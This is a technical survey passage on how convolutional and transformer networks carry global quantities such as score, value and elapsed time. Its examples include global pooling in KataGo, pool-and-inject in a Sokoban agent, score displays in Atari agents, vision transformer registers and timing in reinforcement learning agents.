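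The pooling blocks in the trunk use the maximum instead of $mq$. Without the quadratic term, the best straight-line fit to the area over the eleven widths is $206 + 280l$, which gives 66 instead of 81 on the smallest board (9×9) and 346 instead of 361 on the largest (19×19). A linear readout of a total from one trunk block would therefore be 19% too low on the smallest board and 4% too low on the largest. Later nonlinear layers could correct this.

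Pooling also makes the number of weights independent of board size. KataGo's largest value head pools 48 channels into 144 numbers. If it flattened them instead, it would have 17,328 inputs on a 19×19 board and would need different weights for any other size. In *Polygames*, Cazenave, Chen and colleagues describe a framework with a fully convolutional policy head and a value head that takes the mean and maximum of each channel. They trained a network on 13×13 boards for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network was immediately strong on 19×19, though it needed some fine-tuning before it beat a top human player. Hex is a harder case for pooling than Go because its result depends on one unbroken connection rather than a sum of local parts.

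### How much pooling helps

Wu measured each technique's contribution by removing it and training KataGo for about two days. The full version reached 1,329 Elo. The version without global pooling reached 1,153 and needed 1.60 times as much training as the full version to reach that rating. The 176 Elo gap corresponds to an expected score of about 73% for the full version against the other.

The version without global pooling still used it in the value head and for the pass move, so the value head added up the board the same way in both versions. The 176 Elo difference therefore comes from losing the global information that pooling sends back to the squares. This fits Wu's argument that local moves should depend on the overall situation, but it doesn't show which global information mattered. Knowing the score, tracking a ko and moving information faster could all have contributed.

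Removing pooling had little effect early in training and more later. The main run started with a network too shallow for convolution to cross the board. After about 0.75 days, it switched to a 10-block network whose convolutions reach 22 squares and can cross it. If the shorter runs followed a similar schedule, pooling became more valuable after convolution alone could already connect distant points, so it probably does more than extend the network's reach.

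Another version lacked the training targets for ownership and score. It reached 1,139 Elo, and the full version reached that rating 1.65 times as fast. Wu argues that a win or loss alone gives the network little indication of which part of the board it misjudged. An ownership target concentrates the error at the misjudged points, which directly trains the network to produce the local evidence it must add up to estimate the score. Because this version lacked both kinds of target, the result doesn't separate the benefit of ownership from that of score.

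A value network can also pool in stages. In *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, Cazenave averages 2×2 patches twice, shrinking each 19×19 map to 10×10 and then to 6×6, with more residual blocks after each step. He argues that this suits a value network because averaging the probability of owning each point gives the probability of winning. More precisely, the average is the expected share of the board, which the network still has to convert into a probability of winning. An average Black ownership of 0.51 means a lead of about 7 points, which is close to even after komi, while 0.55 means a lead of about 36, which is usually decisive.

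Cazenave's network won 70% of 200 games against a network without pooling whose file was three times as large. But their final training losses were almost the same, at 511 and 510. The smaller network also trained about twice as fast per batch, and both programs had half a second per move, so part of its advantage may have come from searching more positions.

Pooling doesn't always improve results. *Comparison of AlphaZero with Global-Pooling vs. AlphaZero* describes a 16-block network that trained jointly on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello and played worse than a 6-block AlphaZero baseline. The published code uses pooling only for the pass move and the value head, not inside the residual blocks, so pooled values are never fed back to individual squares. The value head takes the mean of each channel but not the maximum. In Connect 4 and Gomoku, a single line of pieces decides the game, and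 a mean dilutes evidence present at only a few squares. This could explain part of the weakness, but the researchers did little tuning and do not claim that the result refutes KataGo's design.

### Outputs for the score

Predicting only the chance of winning barely requires a network to distinguish a lead of 30 points from one of 50, since both are almost certain wins. KataGo's value head therefore predicts the score as well. It passes its pooled values through one hidden layer with a ReLU, then outputs the probabilities of the possible results, the expected final score and the standard deviation of that score. The expected score is a linear function of the hidden layer, multiplied by 20, so the hidden layer has an exact linear direction for KataGo's own score estimate.

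Another part of the value head predicts a probability for each of 842 possible final scores, from −420.5 to 420.5. For each candidate score, the same small network takes the pooled values, the score and its parity, and outputs how plausible that score is. One loss term rewards the probability placed on the exact score. Another compares cumulative probabilities, so a prediction 2 points off is penalized less than one 20 points off. Training also pushes the separate output for the expected score to match the mean of this distribution, which Wu reports the network learns easily.

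KataGo uses these predictions when it chooses moves. Its search values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, then adds a smaller bonus for points. Early in the main run, finishing 19 points above the expected score on a full-sized board added 0.25, compared with 2 for turning a loss into a win. The bonus levels off for larger margins, so the program gains little by risking a win for a very large score.

Another approach is to predict the chance of winning under many values of komi. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017; neither is the Wu who developed KataGo) describes a program, CGI, with 41 outputs for komi from −12.5 to 27.5. A finished game provides a label for every output. If Black ends with 3 more points of territory than White, Black wins for every komi below 3 and loses for every komi above 3.

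A score can be estimated from the outputs, because the win rate crosses 50% near the komi that would make the game even. In one position, CGI gave Black a 51.1% win rate at a komi of 4.5 and 42.4% at 5.5, which implies a Black lead of 5 points before komi. The actual lead was 3 points. Near the end of games between human players, the prediction was within 2 points about 75% of the time, compared with about 20% at the start.

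The win rates also come in pairs, almost the same at komi of 3.5 and 4.5, then lower at 5.5 and 6.5. The board has 361 points, so if the players own all of them, the difference between their territories must be odd. Only 1.5% of CGI's training games ended with an even difference. The output follows this pattern, so equal changes in komi do not produce equal changes in the win rate.

CGI with the 41 outputs beat a version with a single output in 60.4% of games. Adding an ownership prediction raised its win rate to 67.6%. These networks used fully connected layers rather than global pooling, so the benefit of detailed score targets does not depend on a pooled head.

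CGI also used the outputs to play handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. When the real win rate is far from 50%, the program searches with a different komi that would make the game closer to even. The share of this adjustment that it applies depends on the game phase, which it computes outside the network as the move number divided by 361, minus 0.45. The share falls from 97% at the first move to 50% around move 162 and 6% around move 285. In games where the opponent started with four extra stones, this method raised CGI's win rate from 10.8% to 18.4%.

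Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, reduced the whole curve to two outputs. Their Go program predicts $\alpha$, the expected difference in points on the board, and $\beta$, which measures how settled the result is. The chance of winning is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha + \bar{k} + x)}},$$

where $\bar{k}$ is komi from the current player's perspective and $x$ is any number of imaginary bonus points. Suppose Black is 5 points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5, so $\alpha = 5$ and $\bar{k} = -7.5$. With $\beta = 0.2$, Black has a 38% chance of winning. With $\beta = 2$, the chance is below 1%, although the expected score is the same.

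The parameter $\beta$ behaves somewhat like game phase. Morandin and colleagues estimate that the lowest meaningful value on a 19×19 board is about 0.01, for a very weak player at the start of the game. Near the end, a single point can turn a certain loss into a certain win, and $\beta$ can reach about 10. But $\beta$ depends on how uncertain the result is as well as on the number of moves, so a quiet position could have a high value earlier than a complicated one.

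Games at a single komi cannot determine both outputs. In the example, $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$ would give the same 38%, because $\beta(\alpha + \bar{k})$ is −0.5 either way. Morandin and colleagues therefore took uneven positions from finished games and played them again with a komi that made them roughly even. The different results help to separate the size of a lead from its certainty. They also left komi out of the network's input, because a network given the komi could match the win rate with a misleading pair of values. Their experiments used 7×7 boards, and *SAI* (2019) extended the approach to 9×9.

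### What a Sokoban network sends through its pooling

The DRC offers a rare case in which researchers have traced what a trained agent sends through global pooling. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed this architecture. A convolutional encoder processes the image and sends the result to all three recurrent layers. Each layer stores two stacks of 32 channels, a cell state $c$ and an output $h$, and updates them by

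$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication square by square. The maps $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ come from 3×3 convolutions over the encoded image, the layer's own previous output and the output of the layer below. The network makes three passes per move, which Guez and colleagues call ticks. At each tick, the first layer receives the last layer's output from the previous tick. After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's output and passes it through a hidden layer of 256 units to the policy and value heads.

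Guez and colleagues also added a global shortcut called pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of each channel of $h$, applies a linear layer and copies each output to every square. The network thus computes its own constant planes, which enter the same recurrent layer at the next tick.

Removing pool-and-inject from the DRC slowed learning at first, but the network eventually performed just as well. In KataGo, by contrast, the effect of removing pooling grew during training. The difference may come from the architecture. The DRC's recurrent convolutions can carry information 9 squares per move, enough to cross its 10×10 grid, and its final layers read every square. KataGo has a larger board and scores each ordinary move from local activations, so it depends more on having global information at each point.

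In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 output channels of the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained earlier. Many of these channels store the planned paths of the boxes and the agent. Four others, which they call grid-next-action channels, extract the next move from the plan. Each of the four corresponds to one direction and has a high value at the agent's square when the next move is in that direction.

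Max-pooling then copies this value across the whole grid into one of four pooled-next-action channels. The grid-next-action channel becomes strongly active on the second tick and the pooled-next-action channel on the third. This matches the one-tick delay in pool-and-inject. The final layers use the pooled channels to choose the move.

The maximum suits this task well because it stays the same wherever the agent stands and whatever the size of the grid. A 10×10 grid with one active square has a maximum of 1 and a mean of 0.01. On a 20×20 grid, the maximum would still be 1, but the mean would fall to 0.0025.

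To test this account, the researchers edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. Editing the pooled-next-action channels worked in 99.7% of cases, and editing the grid-next-action channels worked in 98.9%. Editing the channels for the agent's planned path worked in only 53.2%, partly because these channels don't control the move when the agent is pushing a box. The test counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative target actions, which is easier than producing one particular action every time. The pooled channels are also very close to the output, so a high success rate is less surprising there than it would be farther from the output. Still, the result and the analysis of the connections together are strong evidence that the next move normally takes this route.

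Guez and colleagues built pool-and-inject into the architecture, so its presence isn't evidence that networks would develop pooling on their own. The network did learn through training to devote four channels to the next move and to rely on them in its final layers. Those layers could have read the grid-next-action channels directly, but they would have had to learn separate weights for every square where the agent might stand. The pooled copies make the same information available at every square, which may be why the DRC learns faster at first with pooling. An automatic search also found three or four pooled-next-action channels in each of four other networks trained from different random starting points.

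The same channel can hold local information at one tick and global information at another. The channel that signals a move to the left across the whole grid on the third tick also marks the agent's position on the first. A grid-wise probe for the next action could therefore succeed at every square or fail at most of them, depending on which tick it reads.

The next move is a choice among four directions rather than a number such as time or score, so this result shows only that the route can carry global information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest that the network probably computes its value estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. With a penalty of 0.1 points per step, a plan with 30 steps left would reduce the expected reward by 3. The final layers read every square, so they could compute this sum without global pooling. The researchers did not test this, and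 the plan's length could remain implicit in the path channels until the final layers add up the active squares.

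## Numbers tied to particular regions of the image

Some numbers that describe the whole situation have a fixed place in the input. An Atari game draws the score in the same few pixels throughout, and an agent that sees only the image has to read it there. A network could also learn to store a number in a place of its own, such as an unused corner of the map. Experiments show that convolutional agents use displayed numbers, but the evidence that networks learn their own storage places comes from image generators and image classifiers rather than agents.

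### Reading at fixed coordinates

Many video-game agents flatten their last convolutional maps, so the next layer has separate weights for each position. Impala-CNN, a widely used network, turns a 64×64 image into 32 maps of 8×8, then flattens them and passes them to a fully connected layer of 256 units. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 parameters in this network, 84% of them in that layer.

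These weights let the network use place value. Suppose the final maps include one channel per digit, with a 1 wherever that digit appears, and the score fills three neighbouring positions. A unit can give the channel for 7 a weight of 700 at the first position, 70 at the second and 7 at the third. With matching weights for the other digits, the unit outputs the score exactly. Its weights at all other positions can be zero, so a shape that looks like a 7 elsewhere on the screen has no effect.

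Global average pooling removes this option. The mean of the channel for 7 depends only on how many 7s the image contains, so scores of 127, 271 and 712 give the same pooled values. Before pooling, the convolutions would have to distinguish the hundreds, tens and units digits by what surrounds them, for example with a channel for "a 7 with blank space on its left and two digits on its right".

Padding at the edges of the image can partly overcome this. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that zero padding leads convolutional networks to encode absolute position, which networks without padding do not encode. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) describes a network that had to report which cell of a grid contained a picture, using only globally averaged channels. With zero padding it was right 100% of the time, because the convolutions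 had encoded the location in which channel was active. A pooled network can therefore learn that digits near the top edge are the score, but it needs dedicated channels to do so.

The form of the display matters too.

| Display | Example | Weighted sum of the pixels at a fixed place | Average of a suitable channel over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Velocity in CoinRun | Exact, from a single pixel | Mixed with other bright objects |
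| Length of a bar | Oxygen in Seaquest | Exact, by adding up the bar | Exact if nothing else has the bar's colour |
| Digits | Score in Amidar | Depends on the font | Counts digits without their place value |

Digits are the hardest to read. On a seven-segment display, lighting the lower-left segment turns a 5 into a 6 but a 9 into an 8. A weighted sum would have to add 1 for that segment in one case and subtract 1 in the other, so no linear readout of the segments works. Fonts with more pixels can make a linear readout possible. A layer with a ReLU can handle any font, since it can recognise each digit separately.

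Flattening gives each position in the image separate weights, which helps with a score displayed in a fixed place but also encourages a network to learn the same object separately in each place. Trumpp and colleagues replaced flattening with global average pooling and tested both versions on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Their largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the flattened one, with 35% fewer parameters. When they shifted the characters in one game, the flattened network's action probabilities changed much more than the pooled network's.

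### The velocity squares in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. A single frame doesn't show how fast the agent is moving, which it needs to know to time its jumps. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three solutions: giving the network several recent frames, giving it memory, or encoding the agent's velocity in two small squares painted in the upper left corner of each frame. Agents learned adequately with all three but fastest with the painted squares, which Cobbe and colleagues used for their main results.

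The left square shows horizontal velocity, from black for full speed to the left to white for full speed to the right. The right square does the same for vertical velocity, with black for down and white for up. If the shade changes linearly with velocity and $b$ is its brightness from 0 to 1, the velocity is $(2b-1)\,v_{\max}$. The raw image therefore already has a linear direction for velocity, and a flattened probe could read it from one pixel.

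Convolutions apply the same kernels to these squares as to the rest of the image. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. One feature in the third layer responded strongly to coins, and also responded to the horizontal velocity square when that square was white. Coins never appeared in the left half of the agent's view, so the fully connected layers can treat the feature as speed in the upper left corner and as a coin elsewhere. Global pooling would lose this distinction because it combines activations from all positions.

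Trumpp and colleagues also tested CoinRun, but the Procgen version leaves out the velocity squares, so their results don't show how well a pooled network would read them.

### What the score does in Amidar

Researchers often rely on a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the network's output, to judge whether an agent uses a display. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region of the image and measure how much the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that other papers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents and found that only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

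One paper reported that a Seaquest agent's attention moved to the oxygen bar as the air ran out, and that its submarine then surfaced. Another concluded that a different Seaquest agent had not learned the importance of surfacing, and found that it mostly died of suffocation. A paper on Breakout pointed out that the second screen differs from the first only in the score, and suggested that an agent relying on the score pixels might fail there.

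Watching an agent play may not settle the matter either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents trained to imitate an expert using frames in which a few pixels at the top encoded the expert's preferred action. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

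Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the displayed score itself. They trained an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers the paths of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent used A2C, a method that trains a policy head and a value head together, and a three-layer convolutional network. Its saliency maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers proposed two explanations:

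- The agent had learned to associate a rising score with higher reward.
- Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent had built a "lookup table that associates its score and its actions".

They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state, so the altered scores appeared on screen in the normal way. They ran 50 samples of each condition and tracked reward and saliency for the first 1,000 steps.

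| Intervention | What the display showed | Correlation between changes in reward and in saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Decremented | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 |

All four interventions changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early. Performance fell most with the resets and the random numbers, which made scores appear out of order. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern in every condition. One could correctly infer from the maps that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would do the most harm.

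The correlations in the table use object saliency, which masks whole objects to measure their effect. The text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls all but one of them insignificant, but the table gives very small p-values for three of the four. Those p-values are about what 1,000 independent observations would produce. Successive steps of a game are far from independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Even the largest correlation, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation, so the conclusion that saliency is a poor guide to the effect on reward holds whether or not the correlations are significant.

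### How a score can serve as a clock

The drop in reward rules out the version of the first explanation in which only the value head uses the score. In A2C, the value head helps train the policy but does not choose actions during play, so in that case changing the display would have left the agent's play intact. The policy must depend on the score pixels too. It also seems unlikely that the agent simply treated a rising score as a good sign, since a steadily falling score did less damage than one that jumped around.

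In the second explanation, the score works as a clock. In a deterministic game, an agent that repeats the same actions meets the same situations in the same order. The score rises as it goes, so each value corresponds to one stretch of the route. Suppose the usual route earns a point every five steps. A score of 60 then means that the agent is between steps 300 and 304, and the position of its character can identify the exact step. The policy only needs to learn which way to turn for each combination of score and position.

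The score works as a clock that measures progress rather than time. If something delays the agent by ten steps, the score is delayed too and still matches the agent's place on the route, whereas a step counter would run ahead. But the enemies keep moving during the delay, so the score would no longer indicate where they are.

A pure lookup table doesn't fit the results perfectly either. With a frozen score, the agent would retrieve the same entry at every step, which should be about as harmful as using a random score. More likely, the agent combined the score with other cues, so the agent's position could guide it when the score was wrong but steady. The random score changed about 80 times in 1,000 steps and could have repeatedly switched the agent between different parts of its route.

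A more direct test would be to show the agent the score from a later point on its usual route. If the agent uses the score as an index of its position on the route, it should make the turns that belong to that later point. Atrey and colleagues measured reward rather than individual turns, so their experiment shows that the score affects play but not how.

Sonic the Hedgehog provides stronger evidence that an agent can choose its actions from an on-screen display. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels and rewarded them for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard, which includes a timer. They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the reward of 5,000 at which they normally stopped training. This agent could not see obstacles, so it must have chosen its actions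 from the numbers on the scoreboard.

Hiding the scoreboard during training improved performance on 11 unseen levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The velocity squares in CoinRun had the opposite effect to the scoreboard because velocity matters in the same way on every level, whereas a timer predicts the next obstacle only on levels the agent has memorised.

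An agent may not need a display to keep time. Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on only 100 levels, and its value estimate rose smoothly during each level. They suggest that it had memorised the number of steps left, using features that responded to irrelevant background objects. It completed more than 99.9% of its training levels but only about 62% of new ones.

### Places that networks choose themselves

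StyleGAN, a convolutional network that generates images, is a clear example of a network creating its own special region. Most of its images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. Even when the blob was hard to see in the finished image, it was present in all the internal maps at resolutions of 64×64 and above.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced the blob to a normalisation step that subtracts each map's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

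$$\hat{x}(i,j) = \frac{x(i,j)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

This normalisation removes information about how strong a map is compared with the others. But a large spike at one position can restore control over that strength, because its height determines how much the normalisation shrinks the rest of the map. Suppose the ordinary values in a 64×64 map have standard deviation $s$, and one position holds $640s$. The spike adds about $640^2s^2/4096 = 100s^2$ to the variance, so $\sigma$ is about $10s$ and every other value shrinks tenfold. With a spike of $1{,}280s$, they would shrink twentyfold.

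Two observations support this explanation. The blobs disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation. The roughly 0.1% of images in which no blob formed were severely corrupted, so the generator depended on the blob. A later paper, *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021), also attributes the blobs to activations that grow selectively larger.

Vision transformers show a related effect. They divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in a large model had roughly ten times the usual magnitude. These outliers appeared in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, where each patch resembles its neighbours and overwriting its token loses little information.

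The researchers trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained.

| Quantity to predict | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Model of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The outliers had lost much of their local information and held information about the whole image. They emerged only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. Darcet and colleagues then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that corresponded to no part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches, which suggests that the network had been storing global information in them and now stored it in the registers.

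Later research makes magnitude a less reliable sign of storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and shows that researchers can add registers to a trained model without retraining it. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), large magnitudes are not the root cause. Registers reduce them, but background patches can still carry information about the whole image.

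Neither StyleGAN nor these vision transformers are agents. The transformers can also use a stored number at any position in the next layer, whereas a convolutional network would first have to move it out of the corner where it is stored.

### Whether any agent does this

The nearest examples among agents are robot-control models built on transformers. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a policy with 8 added registers for each of three cameras, along with other spare tokens. Its designers added them because transformers repurpose some tokens to absorb excess attention and lose the information in them. Absorbing attention is different from storing a number, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds that some heavily attended tokens contribute almost nothing, while others broadcast content to other tokens.

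In *RetoVLA* (2025), a robot policy reuses the register tokens of its vision model, and replacing them with noise lowers the policy's success rate. This shows that an agent can depend on global information in dedicated tokens. But the designers supplied those tokens and routed them to the policy, and nobody has identified a particular scalar in them.

No published work seems to show a convolutional agent storing a global scalar at a single learned position. In the DRC, researchers have mostly found the opposite. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines plans that the network stores at the squares they describe, and the pooled-next-action channels copy their signal to every square. But the researchers were mainly looking for plans, so they might have missed a number stored in a corner.

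Several conditions would make such storage more likely, the first being unused space in the image. Walls enclose every Sokoban level, so the 36 squares around the edge of a 10×10 grid never hold a box or the agent. A Go board has no such squares at the start of a game, since a stone can go on any point.

The network also has to find the same place each time, and zero padding makes this easy. For example, a kernel can add the value above each square to the value on its left. On a map filled with ones, the sum is 0 in the top left corner, 1 along the rest of the top and left edges, and 2 everywhere else. Then $\max(0,\,1-\text{sum})$ is 1 in that corner and 0 on every other square. A later layer can use this marker to write a number only in that corner.

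Finally, the network needs a way to get the stored number back to the places that use it. A flattened final layer, like the one in Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, would let the policy and value heads read a number from any corner. Normalisation is another way, if the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current map, as StyleGAN does. Batch normalisation, which Cobbe and colleagues tried in CoinRun, uses running averages from training when the agent is tested, so a spike in one frame can't rescale the rest of that frame. The DRC's outputs can't contain a StyleGAN-like spike anyway, because their formula keeps them between −1 and 1.

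Whether researchers noticed a number stored this way would depend on the probe they used. Suppose one channel of a 10×10 map holds a scalar in a corner and unrelated values of similar size on the other 99 squares. A pooled probe on that channel would have an R² of only about 0.01, because the scalar is just one of the 100 values pooled. A grid-wise probe would do no better, since only one square in a hundred is informative. A flattened probe could put all its weight on the corner and recover the number exactly.

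## Keeping track of elapsed time without a clock

An on-screen score can serve as a clock, as in Amidar. A Go board also records time indirectly, since a position with 100 stones has had at least 100 moves if the game began with an empty board. But many tasks display nothing that changes steadily with time. In Sokoban, the same arrangement of boxes can occur at step 5 and at step 95, producing identical frames. A network that processes one frame at a time must then produce the same value and the same action probabilities at both steps, however many layers it has. To tell the two steps apart, the agent needs either memory or a way to make a change in the environment that later frames will show.

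### How a deadline changes the value of a state

An agent needs to know the time when its best action or its expected reward depends on it, and a deadline often has this effect. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tasks that stop after $T$ steps. The value of a state $s$ is the expected sum of future rewards. With a deadline, this sum ends at step $T$, so it depends on the number of steps left:

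$$v(s,\,T-t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T \mid S_t = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In effect, the task contains $T$ copies of every state, one for each number of steps left. An agent that cannot distinguish the copies learns a single average value for all of them.

Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. Once in state B, it can't leave and loses 1 point at every later step. Suppose the episode lasts four steps and $\gamma = 1$.

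| Steps left when the agent jumps | Reward for jumping | Penalties in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to stay for three steps and jump on the last, for a total of 1. An agent without a clock that tried jumping equally often at every step would learn a value of −0.5 for jumping, the average of the four totals, so it would stay in A throughout and earn 0. Jumping at random doesn't help, because an agent that jumps with probability $p$ at each step loses 2 points with probability $p$ and gains 1 point with probability $p(1-p)^3$, which is never more than $p$.

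The blur can also give value to states from which the reward is out of reach. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost 1 point and each episode lasted three steps. The agent used Q-learning, which updates each estimate partly from the estimate for the next state. On the last step there is no next state to learn from. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the value without a clock settles at

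$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + 0.99\,v(s')\right) - \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where $s'$ is the best neighbouring cell. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. If the smaller goal is too far away to matter, the formula gives 31.3 two steps from the larger goal, 19.7 three steps away and 12.0 four steps away. Three steps can never cover the last of these distances, so the agent should stay where it is and earn 0. Instead it sets off and pays for every move.

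When Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the input, the agents could adapt to it. In one task, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue advances it with probability 50%, while overtaking advances it with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. The agent with a clock learned to adjust how much risk it took based on the time and distance left. Agents without a clock could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each place in the queue.

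The discount factor affects how much the clock matters. If an agent earns 1 point per step, its value with $k$ steps left is $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100.0 with 1,000 steps left, 99.3 with 500, 63.4 with 100 and 9.6 with 10. The value therefore barely changes during the first half of a 1,000-step episode. With $\gamma = 1$, it falls by 1 at every step. In a pole-balancing task of this length, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock learned the decline accurately, whereas the standard agent learned a constant value.

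Time limits that exist only to restart training from varied positions should not affect behaviour. For these limits, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the final state when the limit interrupts an episode. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. A similar robot with a clock and a real limit of 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued.

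These robot-control agents receive lists of numbers such as positions and velocities, so they have no convolutional encoder. But the argument depends only on what the input contains, so it also applies to agents that receive images. It also explains why many agents manage without a clock. They may rarely reach the time limit, as in Atari games with a limit of five minutes, or rarely encounter the same state at different times. If the limit never varies, counting steps from the start is as good as knowing the time left.

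### Reproducing an interval with and without memory

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner et al., 2019) adapts an experiment from research on humans and monkeys to study how agents track time. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by shifting its gaze. A red cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later by a yellow one. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a green target. It receives a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval between the cues.

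Both agents have a residual convolutional encoder, whose output passes through a fully connected layer of 256 units to a controller of 128 units. One agent's controller is an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. The other agent's controller is a feedforward layer, which carries nothing over. The controller's units are separate from the convolutional maps and don't correspond to positions on the screen.

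The recurrent agent was almost perfectly accurate, including on intervals it had not trained on. Deverett and colleagues summarised its 128 memory values by their first principal component, the weighted combination that varies most. This number rises after the red cue, then falls after the yellow cue, returning to its initial value after the same length of time. For example, if it rises by 1 per frame for 40 frames and falls at the same rate, it takes 40 frames to return. Its value at the yellow cue records the interval, so the agent needs no separate record.

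The feedforward agent also learned the task, but it learned more slowly and was less accurate. It waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and it generalised less well to new intervals. After the red cue, its gaze followed nearly the same path in every trial. When the yellow cue appeared, its gaze left this path and took another to the target. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after "stigmergy", a term for coordination through traces left in the environment.

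In a simple version of this strategy, the agent starts from a cross on the screen and shifts its gaze one pixel to the right per frame. After 40 frames, the cross appears 40 pixels to the left of the centre of its view. The position of the cross shows how far the agent has moved, so the network needs no memory to continue. At the yellow cue, the agent switches to a second path that takes 40 more frames to reach the target. This path must pass through different positions from the first. The yellow cue only flashes, so if the paths overlapped, the frames would not show whether the agent was still measuring the interval or already reproducing it.

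This strategy turns elapsed time into the location of the cross, which the convolutional layers' maps represent. A fully connected layer can then recover the number of frames by giving each column a weight proportional to its distance from the centre. The strategy depends on the agent being free to move its gaze, because if the experiment held its gaze still, the frames during each interval would all be alike.

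### Timing in a simulated kitchen

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, August 2026) presents a set of timing tasks in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. The six input channels show such things as the agent's position, what it is carrying and whether the oven is on, but nothing in them changes as the soup cooks.

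A convolutional encoder reduces the maps to 64 features. One type of agent passes these straight to the policy and value heads. The other types first pass them through a recurrent layer of 8, 125 or 256 units, which is either an LSTM or a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN). A CTRNN is inspired by biological neurons, and here it has a quarter as many weights as an LSTM of the same size.

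In the bisection task, the oven runs for a short or a long time and shows when the soup is ready. The agent must then deliver the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. The experiments used 14 pairs of durations, such as 4 and 12 steps.

| Recurrent layer | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of these, runs that distinguished the durations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.3% |
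| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |

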